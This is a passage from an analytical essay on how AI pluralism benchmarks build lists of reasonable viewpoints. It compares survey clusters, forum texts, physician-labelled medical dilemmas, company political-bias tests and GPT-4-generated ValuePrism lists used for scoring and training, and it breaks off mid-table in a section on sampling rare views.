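LLM-Cov = |{h ∈ H : d(h, M) ≤ ε}| / |H|

IBR = |{m ∈ M : d(m, H) ≤ ε}| / |M|

LLM-Cov is the share of human responses that have a model response nearby, and the in-boundary rate (IBR) is the share of model responses that fall inside the human region. In the researchers' illustration, four people suggest uses for a rope: lasso cattle, lasso cows and steer, make a swing, and wear it as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using it as a lash. Three of the four human responses have a model response nearby, so coverage is 0.75. Two of the model's three suggestions fall inside the human region, so its IBR is two thirds. Lassoing counts twice in the coverage score because two people suggested it. If the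 human responses were reduced to a list of distinct ideas, the list would have three entries and coverage would be 0.67.

The researchers tested five open models on three tasks: finding unusual uses for objects, naming unrelated words, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. On average, the models covered 35, 39 and 47 percent of the human responses, respectively, while a fresh human sample of the same size covered about 89 percent on each task. The shortfall was largest for unusual responses, such as stories with characters from outside the Harry Potter books.

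The size of the gap depends on the radius. On the unusual-uses task, the models' coverage was 21 percent of the human level with a small radius and 60 percent with a large one. Their coverage was below the human level at every radius the researchers tried, so the finding that these models cover less is more reliable than any particular figure.

Even without a list, someone has to decide which responses belong. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread*, a workshop abstract on the same framework, starts from "a sample of legitimate human responses". Removing the strangest stories from that sample shrinks the region and will probably raise the models' coverage.

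The boundary also cannot identify legitimate responses. About 10 percent of the fresh human fan fiction fell outside it, compared with 3 percent of the models' stories, even though the fresh passages came from the same collection as those used to define the region. Researchers can accept a whole collection of fan fiction without much controversy, but on immigration policy someone would have to decide whether to include a post calling for violence in the sample. Someone writing a list of viewpoints faces the same decision.

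### Who has already filtered the texts?

Existing texts are attractive because no panel or second poll has to certify a view. The writers also didn't know they were contributing to a benchmark, so researchers couldn't steer them with seed statements. Human validation is also labor-intensive, and Nie and colleagues complain that it limited the size of PERSPECTRUM, an earlier dataset built from debate websites.

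But a view reaches the dataset only if someone who holds it uses the platform, bothers to post, and gets past the moderators.

A reviewer of PluralEval pointed out that Reddit's users are heavily male and politically unrepresentative. Mundada and colleagues promised to acknowledge the skew and interpret their results as specific to Reddit. They added that PluralEval would work with other sources, which is true, but each of those also draws on a particular group of people. Wu and Bodhwani note that an online community may reflect self-selection as well as shared norms, so a view missing from a forum may be held by people who never joined.

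Differences in who posts distort the results further. Suppose 900 of a forum's 1,000 members want to keep the streets as they are and one in a hundred of them posts, while 20 want to ban private cars and half of them post. The thread would contain nine comments for the status quo and ten for a ban. An unweighted list would include both views, so coverage would be unaffected, but a weighted score would treat the ban as slightly more popular. If another 30 members would accept expansion with exemptions but never post, the list would omit their view.

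Moderation comes closest to a judgment about which views are reasonable. On Reddit, volunteers enforce each community's rules. If the moderators of an economics forum delete answers that contradict mainstream economics, a list drawn from the remaining answers will show consensus where people disagreed. The moderators made that decision to run a forum, and a benchmark builder who collects the remaining comments adopts it without seeing what they deleted. Nie and colleagues remove moderators' own posts from their Reddit pool, but this doesn't restore the posts that moderators deleted. Kialo's moderation matters more for PERSPECTRA, because all of its viewpoints come from Kialo, but the researchers don't say who moderates the site or how when they describe their sources.

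Models may also have trained on some of the texts behind a list. Majer and colleagues estimate that a public collection of web pages used to train the OLMo models contains about 150,000 Goodreads reviews, and they found 77 of their 100 books in it. They see this as evidence that the models had enough material to reproduce readers' diversity. The Goodreads data ends in 2017, before chatbots could have written any of it. Recent forum posts may include chatbot-written text, so a list built from them might partly test models against their own earlier output.

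Viewpoints extracted from existing texts aren't certified as reasonable, and how much this matters depends on the subject. A reader who found a novel boring can hardly be mistaken about that, so almost any sincere review can go on the list. In an economics thread, however, ten people can repeat the same false claim about rent control and form a coherent cluster. Strict moderators would have removed the claim, which would make the list easier to defend as a list of reasonable views. But the list would then depend more on the judgement of a few volunteers, and people who believe the claim could fairly say that someone had excluded them.

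## What list results when researchers or experts write it?

Researchers who write the reference set themselves don't depend on who joins a survey or posts on a forum, and they can make the list as short as they like. The shortest list in use has two entries, "yes" and "no".

### Yes, no and both

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, used this list to study how alignment changes a model's answers. Alignment here means the further training that turns a "base" model, which only continues text, into a helpful assistant. They took 434 short questions on controversial topics, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and sampled five answers to each from base and aligned versions of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model. GPT-4 then sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other", which covered replies that were off-topic or gave no answer.

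Most of the base model's answers gave only one side. The aligned model gave both sides far more often, and its five answers to a question were more alike. Lake and colleagues conclude that alignment reduces distributional pluralism but increases Overton pluralism. They tested the smallest Llama 2, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

A two-item list is easy to apply, but it can leave out many positions. The reply on car-free streets that argued for broad expansion and for the status quo covered only two of the four positions, yet it would get the best possible label, "both", as would a reply that covered all four. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that "it depends" may be the right answer to some of their questions, but it has no separate category. "Both" can also be the wrong answer when the evidence settles the question.

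Lake and colleagues ran a second comparison that needed no list of positions. On 50 open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated how much of each base-model answer also appeared in the aligned model's reply, and how helpful the base answer was. The base answers with the most missing content tended to be rated unhelpful, so they conclude that alignment loses little of value. But this counts missing content as a loss only if GPT-4 finds the base answer helpful, and it might well give a low rating to a blunt statement of an unpopular view.

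OpenAI later objected, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), that existing benchmarks often use multiple-choice questions, which cover only a narrow slice of how people use chatbots. Its example is the Political Compass Test. The objection applies only partly to Lake and colleagues, whose models wrote free text. People also do ask chatbots two-sided questions, such as "Is piracy theft?", which came from the crowdsourced PRISM collection. The weakness is in sorting the answers into two sides, because a question that invites a yes or no can have five reasonable answers.

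Two-sided scoring is still used. *The Washington Post* tested chatbots for political leanings, in an analysis that Business Today covered in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (June 2026). According to The Decoder, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93 percent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning answers 80 percent of the time. This kind of scoring would count a reply that detailed two rival left-leaning policies as presenting only one side.

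### Four values from medical ethics

Experts can supply a richer list when their field already has one. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, tested 12 models on 50 clinical dilemmas and scored their explanations with an adapted version of the OvertonBench measure. Their list comes from principlism, a framework that doctors widely use to reason about ethics. It has four values:

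- autonomy, or respecting the patient's wishes
- beneficence, or acting in the patient's best interest
- nonmaleficence, or avoiding foreseeable harm
- justice, or balancing individual and public goods fairly

Each dilemma has two recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. Chandak and colleagues call the set of cases VALUEPRISM, a name it shares with an unrelated dataset from 2023.

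The language model GPT-5.2 wrote the first drafts. For each one, it recast a case from the medical literature as a new dilemma, revised it once, and labelled whether each recommendation promoted, violated or was neutral toward each value. Physicians had time to review 110 of the 287 resulting cases, and they rejected 60. One physician could approve, edit or reject a case, and a second, who didn't know the first one's verdict, then approved or rejected it.

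The physicians also edited 24 of the 50 cases they kept, changing a median of 42 percent of the words in the edited vignettes, and corrected the value labels in 18. This was substantial work, but closer to correcting a machine's draft than to writing a list from scratch. GPT-5.2 was also one of the 12 models tested.

The labels define the window for each case. A recommendation gets +1 for a value it promotes, −1 for one it violates and 0 if it is neutral. Subtracting the second recommendation's number from the first's shows which of the two the value favours. In the psychiatric case, beneficence and nonmaleficence favour the involuntary hold, while autonomy and justice favour discharge. The coverage score gives the two sides equal weight:

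Coverage = ½ × (share of the values favouring choice 1 that the reply mentions + share of the values favouring choice 2 that it mentions)

A reply that discusses benefit, harm and autonomy but ignores justice scores ½ × (2/2 + 1/2) = 0.75. Because the two choices count equally, a value matters more when it is the only one favouring its choice. If three values favour one choice and one favours the other, leaving out the lone value lowers the score by 0.5, while leaving out one of the three lowers it by about 0.17.

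Average coverage across the models was 0.86 (95 percent confidence interval 0.80 to 0.90). This is more than twice the 0.39 that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found with OvertonBench, but the clinical test is much easier. Its list never has more than four values, and one sentence about a value is enough to cover it, whether or not anyone feels represented.

Chandak and colleagues also calculated an emphasis score, which measures how much of the reply discusses each value rather than just whether the reply mentions it. The score was 0.61 (0.59 to 0.63). They suggest that models may devote more words to the values that support their own recommendation, which is plausible because the prompt told the models to recommend one of the two options. But the formula averages the two sides, so the score alone doesn't show how lopsided the explanations were. A reply with an emphasis of 0.9 on one side and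 0.32 on the other gets the same 0.61 as a reply with 0.61 on both.

A language model also labeled each sentence with the values it discussed. Two reviewers checked 1,119 sentences and found the labels justified in about 86 percent of them.

### What principlism adds and what it leaves out

Principlism gives the researchers a list that existed before anyone tested a chatbot, so they can't have tailored it to flatter a model. It comes with definitions, which make it possible to label 50 different cases in the same way. It also deliberately doesn't rank the four values, so a reply doesn't need to reach any particular conclusion to score well. (VITAL, another health benchmark, relies on values that a language model generated.)

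But the four values, like the Kialo arguments, are considerations rather than answers. Two doctors can care about all four values and still disagree about the psychiatric patient because they weigh the values differently. A reply that mentions all four values has full coverage but may represent only one doctor's view.

When Chandak and colleagues asked each model the same question ten times, it typically gave the same recommendation at least nine times on about 82 percent of the cases. A panel of 25 physicians was far more divided. On 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70 percent of their votes. If the Overton window had consisted of the two recommendations, the models' explanations would have looked much less pluralistic, because each one ended in support of a single option.

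Compromises are also missing, because the researchers designed the cases to have no obvious third option and to make waiting difficult. This lets them compare decisions, but in a hospital the most popular answer to a dilemma might be to wait a day or ask for a second opinion.

The four values also determined which disagreements could enter the benchmark. One common reason for rejecting a case was that its conflict "did not map clearly onto the four values". One case that was included involves a premature newborn with severe brain bleeding whose parents want all life-sustaining treatment to continue. Some parents in that position believe that life is sacred whatever its quality. The list can record this belief under autonomy, as a wish that doctors should respect, or perhaps under beneficence, as a view about the child's interests. It has no entry for the belief as a claim about what is right,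 so a model's score doesn't drop if it omits that claim.

### Deciding through the choice of questions

OvertonBench's viewpoints come from participants' votes, but its researchers had already shaped the list by choosing the questions.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues began with 30 political questions and kept 15. They used the pilot study with 100 Americans to exclude questions if nearly everyone agreed on them, if people of all political identities mostly chose the neutral stance, or if participants considered them very unimportant. This makes sense for a benchmark about disagreement, because there is little for a model to cover when almost everyone gives the same answer.

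The evidence of consensus was thin, though. Each person in the pilot answered three of the 30 questions, so each question had about ten respondents. If 15 percent of the population dissents on an issue, a random group of ten will contain no dissenter about 20 percent of the time. A question could therefore seem to have consensus when a real minority disagrees, and dropping it removes the minority view from the benchmark before anyone can vote on it. The appendix that describes the filter gives no cut-off for near-consensus.

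The other 45 questions involved more judgement. The researchers read the part of PRISM that deals with values, picked about 70 candidates by hand, and removed near-duplicates. They wanted neutrally worded questions that asked for an opinion and could "elicit multiple reasonable viewpoints". The last criterion required them to decide which disagreements were reasonable before the participants saw any of the questions. One question that met it was "Should women be mostly homemakers?" The researchers would have rejected a question if they thought it had only one reasonable answer, even if a tenth of the country disagreed.

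Excluding questions that require specialist knowledge was fair to the participants, but it removed the questions where experts would add the most.

The clinical study filtered its dilemmas in a similar way and reported more of its criteria. GPT-5.2 checked each draft for whether both options were legally defensible, whether accepted clinical guidelines already settled the decision, and whether reasonable people could disagree. The law and the guidelines therefore helped set the limits of reasonable disagreement. This benchmark would tend to leave out cases where a doctor might disagree with the accepted decision because they think the guideline is wrong.

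### Company tests of political even-handedness

AI companies have written their own lists of political viewpoints, mostly with two sides per topic. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Both prompts in a pair ask for the same kind of help, such as a persuasive essay, but from opposing political positions. Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judges whether the two replies are similarly helpful.

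Anthropic chose both the topics and the sides. According to *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical description of the test, the team started with 60 broad categories that commonly come up in American politics, such as abortion and police reform, and divided them into the 150 topics. Each topic has one pair of opposing positions. Every topic counts equally, though Anthropic acknowledges that an ideal test might give more weight to the issues that matter most to the public.

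Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness, at 97 percent, and GPT-5 scored 89 percent. For four other models, Anthropic also gave the share of replies that acknowledged opposing views:

| Model | Even-handed pairs | Replies that acknowledge opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

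The gap between the columns shows how much even-handedness differs from coverage. Suppose one user asks for an essay in favour of car-free streets and another asks for one against them. A model that writes two equally good, completely one-sided essays is perfectly even-handed, but each essay contains only one of the four positions, so its coverage is 0.25. This isn't a failing in the model, because neither user asked for the other side. Anthropic tests whether people with opposing views get equally good help, whereas a coverage benchmark tests how many of the positions a single user gets to read.

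Graders can disagree even in two-sided grading. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as a second grader, sometimes rated a pair of replies even-handed when one reply was neutral and seemed helpful but avoided the actual request. The two graders disagreed most on Llama 4.

OpenAI's test comes closer to measuring coverage. It has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, which OpenAI took from the platforms of the major US parties and from cultural issues such as parenting and gender roles. Each topic has five prompts, ranging from "liberal charged" through neutral to "conservative charged". One of the five kinds of bias it measures is "asymmetric coverage", which includes leaving out perspectives when several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user hasn't asked for just one.

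However, OpenAI has no list of those legitimate viewpoints for each topic. It wrote reference answers that follow its published rules for ChatGPT, used them to develop the grading instructions, and had GPT-5 do the scoring. The grader can penalise an omission, but it can't calculate what share of the viewpoints is missing without a count of them. Even the reference answers didn't get a perfect score. The five slants also range only from liberal to conservative, so a view that both parties reject may never come up.

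Both companies were under some political pressure and graded their own products on topics they had picked. Fortune (2025) covered Anthropic's test in the context of the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can at least check its choices. It has continued this testing, and a later system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) includes a section on political bias and even-handedness.

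A model could do well on neutrality and badly on coverage. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores with human ratings of political slant, the models with higher coverage tended to look more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). They suggest that a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out minority views. With only seven models, the correlation could easily be due to chance, but the explanation is sensible. In an article on research into perceived slant, Stanford's business school raises the related worry that a neutral stance may reinforce the status quo, and Hall, one of the researchers, sees "no clean solution".

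### Should experts write the list?

The best argument for experts is that they know the evidence. Physicians threw out many of GPT-5.2's dilemmas because the decision depended mainly on clinical facts or was settled by who could legally decide for the patient. Survey participants would probably have missed this, and a list built from their votes might have presented a medical mistake as a viewpoint. Expertise is less useful on "Do you believe in God?", where there is no comparable body of evidence, and it can answer only part of a mixed question. An economist can tell a city how car-free streets affected shop revenues elsewhere, but not how much revenue a quieter street is worth.

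The clinical study gives only modest support to the expectation that experts who share a framework will also be more consistent than a crowd. Eight physicians relabelled the 50 cases without seeing the original labels, and any two of them agreed on 59 percent of the labels. They matched the original labels 70 percent of the time, although they had all helped to build or approve the benchmark.

Chandak and colleagues point out that 83 percent of the disagreements were about whether a value was relevant, and that physicians seldom disagreed about its direction. But relevance is crucial to a coverage score, because a value labeled neutral for both choices is excluded from the window. If a physician marked justice as irrelevant to the psychiatric case, the reply that scored 0.75 would score 1.0.

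Expert lists are at least easier to challenge. Each label in the clinical study has a written definition, and the researchers released the cases, so a critic can dispute, for example, the claim that discharging the patient promotes justice. Nobody can dispute a cluster of survey participants in the same way, because the cluster has no stated reasons. This seems to be an advantage, though it does little for a critic who rejects the whole framework.

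The usual objection to using experts is cost, which Sorensen and colleagues raised when they first proposed the window. Physicians saw only 110 of the 287 drafts because their time was limited, and the survey took each panel member about an hour, unpaid. But researchers can reuse a finished list. In July 2026, Chandak and colleagues ran a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 50 cases without recruiting more physicians. Scoring another model with OvertonBench's original method would require new ratings from participants, so experts may be cheaper for a benchmark that people use for years.

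Narrow recruitment is a harder objection to answer. All 25 panel members practised in the United States, and the researchers, who recruited them mainly through academic medical centres, describe the panel as a convenience sample. The panel supplied the comparison decisions and didn't write the list of reasonable viewpoints, but recruiting list-writers the same way would produce a similarly narrow group.

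Experts can list views they don't hold, just as a good scholar of religion can describe beliefs she rejects. Anthropic similarly asks Claude to describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise, which it calls the "Ideological Turing Test". But only the people who hold a view can confirm that they recognise it, so researchers would still have to recruit members of the public to check the experts' list.

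The most serious objection is that expertise in a subject gives nobody special authority over values. Together, the physicians' decisions gave autonomy a weight of about 44 percent among the four values. That weight reflects this group's priorities, and a patient who cares more about avoiding harm has made no medical error. Defenders can answer that experts only need to identify the values at stake and can leave the weighing to others. This is a good reason to keep rankings out of the list, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the physicians couldn't reliably agree on which values were at stake either, and a patient might reasonably see a question of justice where a doctor sees none.

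## What list results when a language model writes it?

In 2023, GPT-4 wrote about 218,000 short moral considerations for a dataset called ValuePrism. They cost $1,043.80 in total, about half a cent each, and no survey or expert panel could produce them at that price. Other researchers have since scored models against these entries, and one team trained models to cover them. That team calls the entries human perspectives, although GPT-4 wrote them.

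### Nine considerations about robbing for food

In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built the ValuePrism dataset to study which values bear on everyday decisions, a year before Sorensen and others proposed Overton pluralism. People wrote its 31,000 situations, which the researchers selected from 1.3 million user queries to Delphi, an earlier AI system that gave moral judgements. For each situation, GPT-4 listed the relevant values, rights and duties, about seven on average. It explained each one and labelled whether it supported the action, opposed it or could do either.

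One user had typed "robbing for eating", and GPT-4 produced nine entries:

| Type | Supports the action | Opposes the action |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Survival; well-being | Security; justice |
| Rights | Right to food | Right to property |
| Duties | Duty to survive | Duty to respect others' property; duty to uphold the law |

Like the four values from medical ethics, these are considerations rather than positions. Some overlap, since the right to property and the duty to respect other people's property are much the same objection. The list also leaves out any blame for the people or institutions that let someone go hungry, which plenty of people would surely bring up.

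### What the human raters checked

Sorensen and colleagues didn't assume that GPT-4's lists were correct or representative, so they ran two large checks.

For the first, they gave a tenth of the dataset to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Three workers judged whether each entry was relevant and well written, and all three approved 91 percent of the entries. All three also accepted 87 percent of the labels for supporting or opposing the action. The researchers asked the workers to add anything GPT-4 had missed, and the workers made a suggestion only 0.35 percent of the time.

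For the second check, the researchers recruited 613 people in the United States and tried to include marginalised groups. Participants read 683 entries for 100 situations and marked whether they agreed with each entry and whether a perspective of their own was missing. They agreed with 81 percent of the entries and reported a missing perspective 30 percent of the time.

The two rates for missing perspectives, 0.35 percent and 30 percent, are far apart. Sorensen and colleagues point out that people can find an entry reasonable without agreeing with it, but this explains the lower approval better than it explains the missing perspectives. They also found that many of the 30 percent had written only "Yes" or something that didn't fit the format, such as "Take care of orphan is not wrong". But the answer about orphans is a position on what to do, which a list of values, rights and duties can't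 include.

The true rate is probably between the two figures. The paper's ethics discussion relies on the lower one, and the 30 percent figure appears only in an appendix.

Another of their experiments suggests that GPT-4's lists were incomplete. The researchers trained smaller models, called Kaleido, on ValuePrism and asked people to compare Kaleido's lists with GPT-4's for 200 situations. One version of Kaleido gave about 11 entries per situation, against GPT-4's seven, and raters preferred its coverage 86 percent of the time. The raters apparently thought the additional entries were worth having, though the researchers acknowledge that people may simply like longer lists.

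The researchers also compared ValuePrism with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a list that people wrote for another purpose. They extracted 41 rights from it and found matches for 97.5 percent. This comparison can reveal omissions because the Declaration doesn't depend on GPT-4's output. However, they searched the whole dataset for matches, so a right that appears under one situation may still be missing from another where it matters more.

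### How the lists became a test

ValuePrism was designed to model human values, and it didn't present each list as the full set of reasonable answers to a question. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) treated its entries as that set.

That paper describes a system in which six small language models comment on a question and a larger model summarises their comments. The researchers trained the six on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. To test the system, they took situations from the Value Kaleidoscope data and used an entailment model to find what percentage of the listed values each answer reflected. The system covered 27.8 percent more than the strongest alternative when it used Llama 2, and 50.3 percent more when it used ChatGPT.

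This test may have underestimated the system. The system's six small models learned from text by people with different politics, so they could well have contributed views that GPT-4 left off its list. The entailment model checked only for the listed values, so such views would not have raised the system's score. The researchers also asked five people to pick the more pluralistic of two answers, and they too tended to pick the system's. Their preference is useful support because it doesn't depend on the list, though it can't show what either answer left out.

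*VITAL* (2025) adapted the approach to health. It took health-related material from several survey and moral datasets, including ValuePrism, and experts reviewed the selection. The benchmark contains 5,245 multiple-choice questions and 13,601 situations, 1,649 of which test Overton pluralism. Those 1,649 have an average of 7.24 options each, close to ValuePrism's average of about seven, which suggests that many of these lists came from GPT-4.

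The lists are still used to test new methods. *VISPA* (2026) presents a method for choosing and activating values inside a model and tests it on both VITAL and the Value Kaleidoscope data, again using an entailment model to measure coverage. What GPT-4 listed in 2023 therefore still affects which new methods look pluralistic.

Wu and Bodhwani apply a stricter standard, which requires a human reference to be based on evidence about actual people, so that nobody mistakes an artificially constructed perspective for a measured one. Their survey includes *Modular Pluralism* and *VITAL* among the works with an eligible test of steerable or distributional pluralism, but not among the four with an eligible test of Overton pluralism.

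### Removing duplicates and filling gaps

If the same point appears on a list as a value, a right and a duty, it counts three times in the coverage score. The researchers behind *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* found at least one redundant entry in 16,123 of the 31,028 ValuePrism situations they processed. They cleaned the lists in three steps:

1. A program flagged pairs of entries with similar meanings.
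2. The language model Qwen3-14B judged each flagged pair three times. If it called the pair a duplicate at least twice, the researchers removed one of the two entries.
3. The researchers discarded 247 situations that now had only one or two entries. For another 3,284 with three or four, Qwen3-14B wrote new entries to bring the total to five, and people reviewed and lightly edited them.

The result, OP-V2, has 30,781 situations. The share without any redundancy rose from 48.0 to 90.8 percent. The researchers measured this with much the same program and language model that had done the filtering, so some of the improvement was to be expected. But the model's judgements seem decent, since they matched human labels about 90 percent of the time on 100 test pairs.

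The minimum of five entries is more questionable. If a situation has only three reasonable perspectives, Qwen3-14B still had to list two more, and a reply that omits them gets a lower coverage score.

The researchers repeatedly call the entries "human reference perspectives" and once call the original content "human-authored", though elsewhere in the same paper they correctly describe ValuePrism's perspectives as machine-generated. GPT-4 wrote the original entries and Qwen3-14B wrote about 4,000 more. People contributed the situations, the ratings and some light editing. It would be fair to call the list partly human-reviewed, but it doesn't record what any group of people said when asked for their views.

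### Training a model towards the list

The same researchers then used OP-V2 to train several small models. Qwen3-14B first wrote about 16,000 sample answers from the listed perspectives, and the small models learned to imitate them. The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The researchers call their version OP-GRPO. Its score has three parts:

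Reward = coverage (up to 1.5) + uniqueness (up to 0.3) + format (up to 0.2)

To calculate coverage, a program pairs each perspective in the answer with at most one similar perspective on the list. The coverage reward rises in steps with the share of the list that has a match. An answer about robbing for food would score 0.9 if it matched four of nine entries, and the full 1.5 if it matched eight. The uniqueness part of the reward discourages a model from repeating itself. Without it, answers kept getting longer during training.

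The researchers tested the results on OP-V2 and on the questions and participant groups from OvertonBench. The OP-V2 score is an entailment model's average confidence, from 0 to 100, that an answer expresses the listed perspectives. The OvertonBench score is coverage as rated by a judge using the researchers' adjusted instruction.

| System | OP-V2 | OvertonBench (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, told to give several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 |
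| Qwen3-8B after OP-GRPO training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |
| Modular Pluralism, with Qwen3-14B | 39.2 | 0.389 |

Training clearly helped Qwen3-8B on both tests. It learned something about giving several perspectives that carried over to groups of real people, which is some support for using generated lists as training material. The small model beat the much larger GPT-5.4 on the kind of list it had trained on, but GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead on the participants' groups. Someone who saw only the OP-V2 scores would probably overestimate how much of human opinion the small model had learned to represent.

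### Missing views that nobody can score

A benchmark can penalise a model only for leaving out views on the benchmark's list. If the language model that writes the list omits a view, no tested model loses points for omitting it too.

Suppose GPT-4 writes the list for the question about car-free streets. It includes broad expansion, expansion with exemptions and the status quo, but omits reopening the streets to traffic. One chatbot gives the three listed positions and scores 1.0. Another gives broad expansion, the status quo and reopening, and scores 0.67. Each chatbot gives three of the four positions that people in the city hold, but the one that leaves out the same position as GPT-4 scores higher.

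Every method of listing viewpoints misses some. A small survey misses rare views partly by chance, so researchers can estimate how often this will happen and recruit more people, and the omissions have little to do with the chatbots being tested. A language model's omissions are more worrying because the tested models may share them, having learned from similar text and gone through similar training. A view might also be missing because a company trained its model to avoid the subject. The company has then acted as a moderator, even though no one decided that the view was unreasonable.

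Training towards the list makes the problem worse. In OP-GRPO, an answer can earn the full coverage reward without mentioning an unlisted view, and adding one earns no extra coverage reward. The imitation stage also trains the model on thousands of answers built from the listed perspectives. Training therefore does little to encourage sensible additions, though it doesn't directly penalize them.

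Sorensen and colleagues wanted Kaleido to predict whether people would find a value relevant, but acknowledged that its training was closer to predicting whether GPT-4 would have listed it. When they asked 18 people about each of 700 entries, Kaleido's relevance scores correlated only weakly (0.25 to 0.31) with the share of people who found an entry relevant.

Human validation doesn't ensure that the list is complete, because raters can approve every entry without noticing what is missing. The 91 percent approval rate shows that most of what GPT-4 wrote was sensible, but it would have been just as high if GPT-4 had listed only the three most obvious considerations every time. Asking raters what is missing does address omissions, but people who have just read seven plausible entries may struggle to think of an eighth, and a view will still go unmentioned if none of them knows about it.

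A better test would ask people for their views before they see any list, then check how many of those views the list contains. OvertonBench's participants wrote more than 3,600 opinions this way, so researchers could generate lists for the same 60 questions and check them against those opinions without running a new survey.

### Can models produce the range of human opinion?

The evidence so far suggests that language models can produce a wide variety of views, but that the variety depends heavily on the prompt and doesn't guarantee a match with human opinion. The circularity would be harmless if models could reliably produce every view that people hold.

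Yao's *More Is Not More* (2026) is the most systematic comparison of ways to prompt language models. Seven chat models answered 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot users, under 19 different conditions. Another language model extracted the separate opinions from the answers, and Yao measured how much they differed in meaning.

Telling a model to consider diverse perspectives made almost no difference. Raising its temperature, a setting that makes its word choices more random, also barely helped. Giving the model a one-sentence identity, such as an elementary school teacher, worked about 2.5 times as well as the best of the four simple methods Yao tried. Adding age, race and other demographic details didn't consistently improve on that, and on three models it reduced the diversity.

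Producing more opinions also didn't make them more varied. The models produced an average of 338 opinions per question without an identity, compared with 204 with a detailed life story. But in samples of equal size, the life stories led to 13 to 61 percent more categories of opinion.

Yao compared single answers, interviews with follow-up questions and group discussions between five artificial characters, and found that these set-ups produced largely different opinions. Combining them gave broader coverage than improving any one of them. ValuePrism's creators asked one model for a batch of entries per situation, which most resembles the single-answer set-up. Yao's result suggests that a list from one prompt will leave out views the same model could have supplied, though it may not transfer completely because ValuePrism's prompt asked for a list of considerations rather than an opinion.

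Yao's measures compare the models' opinions with one another, so a model could score well by inventing opinions that nobody holds. Yao therefore treats broad coverage as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful simulation. Wu and Bodhwani similarly note that, in Overton pluralism, many different answers may still miss the positions people support.

Studies that do compare models with people are less encouraging. Models missed many of the combinations of aspects in the book reviews, and the eight OvertonBench models together did not cover some of the participants' viewpoints. The models might have included those viewpoints if they had been asked to list every possible view instead of answering a question. But the results show that different models can share the same gaps, and a list written by a model with those gaps would not reveal them.

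### When is a generated list worth using?

The case for generating a list is strongest when there are too many questions for a survey. Giving each of the 31,000 ValuePrism situations as many respondents as an OvertonBench question would take around 620,000 participants, even if each person answered three. No one is going to commission a survey that large for situations such as gambling with your boss, so without a generated list there would often be no list.

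A language model can also supply views that a small sample would miss. It was trained on far more writing than any 60 people could produce, and a position that 1 percent of the population holds may have thousands of pages written about it. Sorensen and colleagues found that they could write more accurate lists than GPT-4, but that GPT-4 often wrote broader ones. They describe this as anecdotal, though it fits the common experience that recognising a good consideration is easier than thinking of one.

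These advantages are greatest for moral questions that people have already written a lot about, and smaller for new local disputes or views that people mostly express in private. A model asked about car-free streets in general may never mention that one street is the only route to the hospital, which a resident would point out immediately.

A sensible compromise would be for researchers to draft the list with several models and set-ups, then ask people who haven't seen it for their own views and add any that are missing. That would cost more than half a cent per entry, but researchers could do it for a sample of the questions and report how many views were missing from the models' list.

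## How do fringe and minority views get counted or dropped?

If researchers ask people for their own views before showing them a list, some answers will be rare. The researchers then have to decide whether those answers belong on the list. A view can be rare for different reasons, and the number of people who hold it doesn't show which reason applies.

### Three views that 2 percent of a city might hold

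Suppose three more positions on car-free streets turn up, and 2 percent of residents hold each one:

- Some residents want the city to move all traffic into tunnels. They have little in common apart from this idea.
- Most of the city's blind residents would accept more car-free streets only if the kerbs stay, because they use the kerb to find their way. Few other residents have thought about it.
- Some residents think people should slash the tyres of any car that enters a car-free street.

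Suppose a fringe view, a minority group's view, and a view that most people would judge unacceptable are each held by 2 percent of people. A rule that requires 5 percent support would drop all three, and a rule with no minimum would keep them all.

The categories can also shift or overlap. Other residents might agree about the kerbs once they hear the reason, and a view that many people find unacceptable can still have a large following, though whether that makes it reasonable is a separate dispute.

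To tell the three apart, researchers need to know who holds each view and what everyone else thinks of it. The extra poll on reasonableness that Sorensen and colleagues suggest would help with the second point, since residents with no opinion on kerbs can still recognise a sensible concern. OvertonBench's participants voted on whether they agreed with statements, so a "disagree" vote could mean anything from mild doubt to disgust.

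OvertonBench includes its participants' sex, ethnicity and political party. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used this information to check whether an AI judge predicted people's ratings equally well across groups. They found no significant differences by sex or ethnicity and a very small one by party. The same information could show whether the small clusters come mostly from one group, but they don't report that analysis.

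### How often does a small sample miss a view?

If a share p of the population holds a view and n randomly chosen people answer the question, the chance that none of them holds it is:

P(no holder) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Each OvertonBench question has about 60 respondents, so a view that 2 percent of people hold has a 30 percent chance (0.98⁶⁰) of being absent from the responses. A view that 1 percent hold has a 55 percent chance of being absent.

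The losses grow if a view needs several holders to get onto the list. With a minimum of three, the sample misses the view whenever it contains no holders, one or two. For the 2 percent view, those chances are 0.30, 0.36 and 0.22, which add up to 0.88. The table gives the same calculation for one, three and five holders, the minimum cluster sizes that OvertonBench's researchers tried:

| Share of the population with the view | No holder among 60 people | Fewer than three | Fewer than five |
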